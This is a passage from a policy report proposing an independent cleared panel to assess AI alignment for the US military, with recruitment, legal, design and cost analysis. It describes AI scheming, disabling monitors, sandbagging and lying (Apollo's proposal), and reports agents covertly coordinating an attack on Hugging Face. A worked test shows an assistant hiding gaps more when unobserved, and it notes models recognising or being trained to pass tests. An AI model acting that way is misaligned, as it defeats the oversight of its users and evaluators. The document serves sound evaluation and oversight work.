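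Probably a few dozen people at most have both a security clearance and knowledge of frontier AI. That is enough for the specialist half of a small panel, but it leaves little choice about whom to recruit. If the panel recruited most of them, hardly anyone else with both would be left to check its work.

### The departures of 2026

Several safety-minded people left the large AI companies in the fall of 2026, which could slightly enlarge the pool of recruits. In September Jacob Coxon, who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, quit the industry and accused both companies of "playing with our lives" in a race to build AI that can improve itself (AFP's *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026)).

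Robinson's resignation may matter more to a panel. He had worked on the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), so he would know how a company chooses what to put in one. In an essay in The Atlantic on October 3, he called OpenAI's culture "broken" and argued that its practice of releasing models, then fixing what goes wrong, "guarantees periodic failures." OpenAI replied that it keeps improving its safety measures.

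Not everyone who leaves would be easy to clear. OpenAI also reportedly dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Officials deciding on a clearance would certainly ask about such an allegation, even if it was unfair.

On October 8 Bengio publicly urged others to follow. He wrote that safety work inside the companies wasn't slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicted with making the next model easier to ship. It isn't clear how many people have taken his advice.

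Those who do will have other offers. Bengio founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that is trying to build AI that is safe by design, and invited company researchers to join. The governments of Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to LawZero. An American who took a job there could still apply for a US clearance, but would have to explain working for an organization that foreign governments fund. Bengio is Canadian, so the Pentagon could not ordinarily give him a clearance.

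An advisory panel needs members who will say unwelcome things, and people who resign from AI companies over safety have shown that they will give up money and status to do so. They may also be angry with their former employer, so they shouldn't be the only members who judge its models.

### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

The designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk makes it harder to recruit from a leading AI company. Anthropic's Claude was the first frontier model on the government's classified networks, according to Vincent's *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider* (2026). Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use commercial models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not drop its contract's bans on domestic surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. Hegseth announced the designation in February, and his formal notice reached Congress by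 early March, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

Anthropic sued in two courts. Over the summer a federal judge in San Francisco ruled for the company in a case about a parallel designation and called the Pentagon's actions retaliatory. But on September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon.

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a supply-chain risk, which the law defines as the danger that someone will sabotage or otherwise manipulate a system to disrupt it. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and Katsas noted that these refusals had stopped government users more than once. The company and the Pentagon had also disagreed about whether the contract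 allowed Claude's use in a military operation already under way. Katsas rejected the retaliation claim because he found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulating AI.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). A week later, 17 former national security officials filed a brief supporting a rehearing. The ruling stands until the full court takes the case. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably take it.

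The designation applies to Anthropic's products and contracts, so it doesn't seem to bar a former employee from joining a panel, though an official might hesitate to appoint one while the department is fighting the company in court. Borrowing current staff under a contract with Anthropic would be much riskier. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed in a personal capacity a brief supporting Anthropic, so the dispute may also have made specialists at rival companies less willing to advise the department.

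The ruling may also make companies less open with a panel. Katsas relied partly on Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude. If a company lets Pentagon advisers study when its model refuses orders, the department could use their findings to exclude the company. A panel would need a written agreement on how the department may use what the panel learns.

### Ways around the shortage, and what they cost

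Admitting uncleared members for the unclassified work would add the most candidates, because it would include the foreign researchers who now earn most of the new doctorates. Much of the work on alignment tests isn't secret, and all the briefings for JASON's 2016 study of AI were unclassified. But uncleared members can't see how the military uses a model, so they may design tests that don't resemble real operations, which a model could more easily recognize as tests. Cleared colleagues would have to write realistic but harmless versions of secret situations, which takes time and may leave out the details that matter.

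Former employees of frontier AI companies bring knowledge that a panel can't get from published papers. The panel should require them to sell their shares, and some will refuse because it would cost them a fortune. Confidentiality agreements may also stop them from discussing what they know, unless the Pentagon gets the company to waive those agreements. A one-year waiting period would weaken their ties to the company, but their knowledge would be a year old when they started.

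A company could instead lend the panel one of its engineers for a few weeks and keep paying the salary. The engineer would know the company's current model better than any panel member, but would return to an employer that wanted a favorable report. Loaned engineers could also tell the company how the panel tests models, and the company could then train its next model to pass those tests. The panel should let them answer questions and run software, but keep them out of the discussion of findings and away from any tests it wants to reuse.

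Recusal, in which members step aside from studies that affect their own interests, is easy to arrange but works badly in a small field. If a panel had six specialists, two with ties to each of three companies, a study of one company's model would lose two of them, and the other four would have a stake in its rivals. A study comparing all three companies would lose all six. Recusal is a sensible extra precaution for a panel whose members mostly have no shares in the companies, but the panel would still need to recruit such members.

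The most useful remedy is probably to give independent scientists secure access to the models. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* notes that Los Alamos already runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer. A panel could use a similar arrangement to test models without sending its questions to the company. Professors who worked there year-round would become specialists without owning shares in an AI company.

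This would be the most expensive option. It would require computers and permanent staff to run them, and members would need more than six weeks each summer to stay current. CSIS also warns that bringing AI companies and weapons laboratories together gives hackers more ways in, and a stolen frontier model would be a serious loss. A copy of the finished model would not include the records of how the company trained it or the stronger models it hasn't released. The Pentagon would have to negotiate for those separately, and it would have the most bargaining power before it agreed to buy.

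## Designs for a cleared advisory body on AI alignment

Nobody seems to have published a plan for a "JASON for AI," a group of cleared scientists who would choose their own members and advise the military on whether its AI models are aligned. In 2025 and 2026, many people proposed ways to test frontier models, and several wanted to bring outside experts into government, but very few proposed that cleared outsiders advise on alignment.

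### Published proposals

The closest proposal on alignment came from Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception. In *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security*, Pistillo and Stix (2025) urged the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to test whether a model will *scheme*, or secretly pursue goals that people didn't intend. Testers would check, for example, whether it tries to disable its monitoring, does badly on purpose or lies about its own actions. Before testing, officials would write down the results they expected, and a company would get a full production contract only if its model achieved them. However, the agencies that wanted the model would also judge the results, and the recommendations don't include an outside panel to check that judgment.

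*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes a civilian board, including outside experts, to oversee a hypothetical government project to build artificial general intelligence. The board is modeled partly on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees the Energy Department's nuclear weapons sites. The president appoints the nuclear board's five members and the Senate confirms them. The department must let the members into its facilities and respond to their recommendations, but it can reject those recommendations. The proposed AI board would have more power, because it could forbid the project to train a larger model or use a finished one. But the Pentagon buys its models from companies, so a board overseeing a government project would not cover them.

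O'Brien, Williams and colleagues, in *Building AI Surge Capacity*, proposed a National AI Reserve Corps of people who already have clearances and could join the government quickly in a crisis. The White House's June 2026 memorandum ordered a similar AI National Security Strategic Reserve of vetted outside experts, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, which places specialists in federal offices. A reserve would help with the long wait for clearances. But officials would decide when to call on it, and they are unlikely to call in critics of a program they think is going well.

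Several think tanks wanted to strengthen the government's own testing. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers from the Center for a New American Security, proposed putting the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in charge of AI risk across the government. CAISI is a small civilian office in the Commerce Department that tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with their developers. The report also proposed a formal review after each serious AI incident and regular updates to Congress.

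In June 2026, the president ordered secret tests of how well frontier models can hack. The National Security Agency (NSA) helps write those tests and also decides which models have crossed the threshold. A memo in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* would have FFRDCs run the tests and report that a model exceeds the threshold, does not exceed it, or is "undetermined." Separating the two jobs is sensible, but the tests do not measure alignment, because how well a model hacks does not show whether it will do what its users intend.

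*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes independent auditors who would examine AI companies' confidential information and publish conclusions that outsiders could rely on. Like JASON, the auditors would have access to secrets, but they would have a stronger duty to publish and would check companies' safety claims rather than a commander's use of a model.

### What the government has set up

Congress created the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee in section 1535 of the defense authorization act for 2026 (U.S. Congress, 2025), but reserved no seats for independent scientists. The deputy defense secretary and the nation's second-highest military officer jointly lead the committee, and the other members are mostly the second-ranking officers of the armed services and the Pentagon's under secretaries. The committee must write a policy for evaluating and adopting AI more advanced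 than anything that exists, including AGI, and consider how commanders could override such AI. Some of this work is close to alignment, and the members are in a position to act on good advice about it.

The Pentagon had to set up the committee by April 1, 2026, and the committee must meet at least every three months. *The NDAA*, an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold 2026), found no public sign by June 30 that the Pentagon had set it up. The law doesn't require an announcement, so the lack of one is only weak evidence that the committee didn't exist. As of December 2026, it is still not publicly known whether the committee has met. Congress gave it no staff or money of its own, and its busy members may leave the work to subordinates. It must publish a report by January 31, 2027, and will dissolve at the end of that year.

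Section 1533 of the same act created a separate Pentagon team to assess the AI models the department uses. The team has until June 2027 to write a standard assessment method and until January 2028 to assess the major systems. Basumallik and colleagues point out that a system counts as major only if it has at least 500 users a year. A powerful model that only a few planners use could go unassessed, even though it might do the most harm.

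On September 29, 2026, the White House announced an executive order and an agreement with AI companies, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Days later, President Trump named four officials to lead a White House group called the Super Intelligence Force. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force has no authority in law, so a later president could presumably drop it without asking Congress.

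None of these bodies gives the Pentagon a critic it can't dismiss, and the department may not want one. Hegseth put speed first in his January strategy memo, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment," though by "alignment" he may have meant alignment among offices and not of AI models.

### Five ways to get the advice

An official who did want independent advice on alignment could choose among at least five routes. The times in the table are rough estimates.

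| Route | Time to a first report | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order a study from JASON | One summer, once a contract is in place | The members already have clearances and know how to work together | Probably too few specialists in frontier AI |
| Found a new self-selected group | About two years | It can choose its members for this subject | Someone has to pick the first members |
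| Add a panel to the Pentagon's new board | Six months to a year | Its advice goes to the defense secretary | The secretary picks the members, and the research under secretary can set the questions |
| Use an FFRDC | Six months to a year | Full-time staff and secure computers | The Pentagon pays the salaries |
| Attach cleared advisers to CAISI | About a year | They would work beside people who test models | The Pentagon could ignore them |

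JASON is the quickest choice if the Pentagon has replaced the contract that was running out in 2026. The tasking should ask for AI specialists as full members of the study, as weapons designers were in the 1995 nuclear study. One study would cost little and would show whether the Pentagon would use such advice, though its findings would start to go out of date within months.

A panel of the Science, Technology, and Innovation Board would have the opposite problem. The board will presumably still exist in a few years, but its subcommittees can't brief the department directly, and a new secretary could replace every member. The board is a reasonable place to discuss who should be responsible for AI safety, but a poor one for telling the research under secretary that the department's models have failed.

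FFRDCs are better suited to running the tests. AI companies don't pay them, so the Federation argues in its memo that they have no stake in the result. But the Pentagon does pay them, and it is in a hurry to adopt the models.

CAISI would give advisers some distance from the Pentagon, but its own position is insecure. The June executive order only requires other agencies to consult CAISI's parent agency about the secret hacking tests, and the accompanying national security memorandum doesn't mention the Commerce Department. Horizon reports that OpenAI and other companies wanted CAISI to keep a larger role, and it calls CAISI's future an open question.

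The best arrangement is probably a new panel that chooses its own members and judges the evidence, with an FFRDC running the tests. JASON could do the first study while the new members wait for their clearances.

### A worked design

A panel could have 24 members, with 16 generalist scientists and eight specialists in frontier AI. Each of its rules should prevent a problem that has occurred before.

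Members would elect new members, so that no official could insist on particular people, as DARPA did with JASON in late 2001. Specialists would serve three-year terms, renewable by a vote of the other members, because their knowledge goes out of date quickly. Unlike JASON, the panel would publish its members' names and financial interests. Members could not own shares in AI companies.

The National Academy of Sciences could propose the first eight members, who would elect the other 16. It already keeps a list of qualified people to help the president fill the nuclear safety board, according to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. The Academy would have to look beyond publications in machine learning, because most of the 111 AI experts in a survey cited by the same proposal hadn't heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk.

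At least three sponsors would sign separate contracts, and none could provide more than 40 percent of the money. The obvious candidates are the Pentagon's acquisition office, the Energy Department and the Commerce Department. In 2002 and 2019, a single office could cut off every agency's access to JASON. A second contract already in place would have helped, as it did in 2020. Defense Daily reported that NNSA extended its own contract with JASON that year for up to a year while the Pentagon worked to restore the old one. Finding three willing sponsors may be the hardest part of the design. Even the Federation of American Scientists, which thinks highly of JASON, wrote in 2020 that there was limited demand for such independent evaluations.

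The panel would spend a fifth of its time on questions it chose itself. This would address Mello's complaint about narrow questions. Otherwise, sponsors could easily avoid bad news by never asking about it.

Members would have a right to examine the models, the developers' own test results and the records of incidents in military use. JASON's work on Havana syndrome showed how little even good scientists can conclude from a handful of recordings. Incident records matter because models can fail in ways testers never think of. In 2026, hundreds of isolated OpenAI agents used unauthorized message boards to coordinate an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, according to the Federation's account of that summer. A panel with the full records of such an incident could ask whether any earlier test should have predicted it.

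The Pentagon could obtain this access through its contracts with AI companies. Pistillo and Stix note that in mid-2025 it hired OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI through *other transaction agreements*, flexible contracts in which nearly everything is negotiable. Such a contract could easily include a clause giving the panel access, if the department were willing to insist on it.

The panel would publish a summary of each study within 90 days of giving the sponsor the full report. The sponsor could remove secrets and companies' confidential data, but not findings it disliked. Agencies have withheld even unclassified JASON reports. DARPA refused to release a 2016 study titled "Counterspace," partly because it counted as internal deliberation (Federation of American Scientists). The summary would describe the kinds of behavior the panel had tested for, and how often, but not the tests themselves,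 since developers could train a model to pass them. An article in Tech Policy Press suggests a similar compromise for the government's hacking tests, in which the questions would be secret but the criteria for deciding which models to review would be public.

Any member could attach a signed dissent, and the report would list everyone who had declined to take part. Readers of the 1967 study on nuclear weapons in Vietnam had no such information. Some dissenters may fear for their jobs outside the panel, so it could also copy a practice of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses power plants. The commission lets an employee with a safety concern remain anonymous and send someone else to argue the case before three reviewers.

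The sponsor would have to reply to each finding in writing within 30 days. JASON lacks the record these replies would provide of what happened to the advice. The sponsor could reject a finding but would have to give a reason, as the Energy Department must when it rejects advice from its nuclear safety board. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* would go further and let experts stop a dangerous model. A veto is attractive if the danger is great, but American law generally gives binding power only to government-appointed officials, so a panel with a veto would soon lose the right to choose its own members.

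The Pentagon would have to give Congress 180 days' notice before ending the panel's contract. Congress already requires this notice for JASON, but the new rule would also cover letting the contract expire or requesting no money for the panel.

Contracts could establish most of these rules, but an agency could drop them at the next renewal. Congress should therefore put the right of access, the deadlines, the reply and the notice into law. It should not create the panel by law, because that would probably bring the panel under the Federal Advisory Committee Act and give officials control of its meetings. Congress could instead order the department to keep a contract with the panel, as it did with JASON.

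### What it would cost

The panel would complete five studies a year, four for sponsors and one of its own choosing. Generalists would work 36 days and specialists 60, since specialists would have to follow new models between summers. The daily rate of $2,000 is at the top of the salary range for experienced researchers at frontier companies, not counting shares. The costs of staff, offices and computing are guesses.

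| Item | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Generalists' fees | 16 people × 36 days × $2,000 | $1.15 million |
| Specialists' fees | 8 people × 60 days × $2,000 | $0.96 million |
| Travel and housing | 1,056 working days × $500 | $0.53 million |
| Engineers to run tests | 6 people × $400,000, with benefits | $2.40 million |
| Security and office staff | 4 people × $200,000, with benefits | $0.80 million |
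| Secure offices and networks | Fixed sum | $1.50 million |
| Computing | Fixed sum | $2.00 million |
| Management and unexpected costs | 15 percent of the above | $1.40 million |
| Total | | $10.74 million |

This comes to about $2.1 million a study, roughly four times JASON's average in 2019. Members' fees account for only a fifth of the cost, so the panel could afford to pay specialists well. Doubling the daily rate would raise the total to about $13.2 million.

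Most of the extra cost comes from testing. If another program paid for engineers and computers that an FFRDC already had, the panel would cost about $5.7 million. The Federation's memo suggests $30 million to $75 million for the first year of FFRDC testing and $20 million to $50 million a year after that. Its estimate covers testing each submitted model for hacking skill, which is a much bigger job than five studies.

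### Is a planning assistant fit for a command staff?

Suppose a military command asks the panel whether an AI planning assistant is fit for its staff to use. The assistant reads intelligence reports and proposes targets, which officers approve or reject. "Fit" is too vague to test, so the panel would agree on narrower questions with the command and write down before testing what results would count as failure.

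The panel might start with whether officers could check the assistant's work at wartime speed. Kane and Chaudhry, citing a book on Project Maven, give a pace of 5,000 targets in a single day. At ten minutes per target, checking them all would take 833 hours, or 84 officers working ten hours each. If the command had only 20 officers working those hours, they could spend 2.4 minutes on each target. The panel could conclude from this alone that the command had too few people to check the targets properly, even if the model was perfectly aligned.

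The panel could then find out how many mistakes those officers would catch. Testers would put known errors in the assistant's lists during an exercise and count how many the officers approved. People tend to trust a detailed, confidently worded recommendation from a machine, so the officers might miss errors they would have caught in a colleague's work.

Testers could look for misalignment by preparing 400 cases from old exercises, each with an important intelligence report missing. A well-behaved assistant should point out the gap. In half the cases, testers would tell the assistant that an officer will check everything, and in the other half that nobody will have time to check.

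Suppose the assistant hides the gap in four of the 200 checked cases (2 percent) and 16 of the 200 unchecked ones (8 percent). The difference is six percentage points, with a 95 percent margin of error of about four, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The panel could report that the assistant was less honest when it believed nobody would check, and advise the command not to rely on it without supervision. The panel would not know why the assistant behaved this way, and might ask its specialists to find out.

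A good result would prove less. If the assistant hid the gap in four cases of each kind, the margin of error would still be about 2.7 percentage points. If one in ten of the 5,000 targets had a gap in its evidence, the assistant might hide about 14 more gaps a day when nobody was checking, and this test could easily miss that. The assistant might also have recognized the old exercises as tests. The panel could say only that it found no difference, and how large a difference it might have missed.

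No panel could certify the assistant as aligned. Pistillo and Stix write that, to their knowledge, no test can guarantee that a model will behave as intended, and that tests can only detect when it doesn't. They compare testing to a background check, in which investigators look for reasons to distrust someone.

They also point out that a model can follow its developer's rules and still work against its military users. A rule protecting privacy, for example, might lead it to hold back during intelligence work. The panel could show the command where the rules conflicted with its orders, but officials would have to decide which should prevail and whether the assistant's speed was worth the remaining risk.

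The panel could still give practical advice. Pistillo and Stix suggest trying a new model on unclassified, low-stakes work before giving it more access, and sending it back to the laboratory if it misbehaves. For example, the command could have the assistant plan supply deliveries for a few months before letting it propose any targets.

### Objections

Officials could present the panel's review as an endorsement. They might quote "no difference found" and leave out the margin of error, much as Judd seized on JASON's phrase about show-stoppers to defend Brilliant Pebbles. Anyone could check the quotation against the public summary, and the panel could correct a misleading one within days. But a sponsor determined to field a model could still tell soldiers that independent scientists had reviewed it, and most soldiers would never read the summary. If sponsors kept doing this, the panel's members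 should refuse to work for them.

The panel would also be slow, and companies release new models many times a year, so it should review the testing methods and leave individual models to full-time staff. Each finding would lapse after a year, or sooner if a developer changed its training substantially. DARPA plans a similar process for AI Forge, its university research program on AI for national security, and will revisit the program's research questions every six months.

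Even then, a new kind of model could make a method useless a week after the panel had endorsed it. The official alternative is hardly faster, since the Pentagon's assessment team doesn't have to assess the major systems until 2028. But if models change too quickly for anyone to check the tests, the panel should say that this is a good reason to keep the models away from targeting.

The Pentagon has its assessment team, its steering committee and a responsible AI program that can't fill its posts, and CAISI and the NSA also test models. None of these bodies clearly has the job of checking the testers, which a small panel could do. The number of existing bodies is a good argument against creating another organization to test every model, but not against such a panel. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) suggests that government testers could be faster and more independent than private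 assessors, since there are only about five frontier companies to cover.

Duplication would do more harm in recruitment, because perhaps only a few dozen people have both the necessary knowledge and a clearance. A specialist who joined the panel might otherwise have taken one of those empty Pentagon posts. The panel should therefore recruit mainly professors who would not take a full-time government job, and share members with the new expert reserve so that the government clears them only once. If the Pentagon could hire only six good specialists, it should put them on its own staff first, because the panel would need staff to run the tests it checks.
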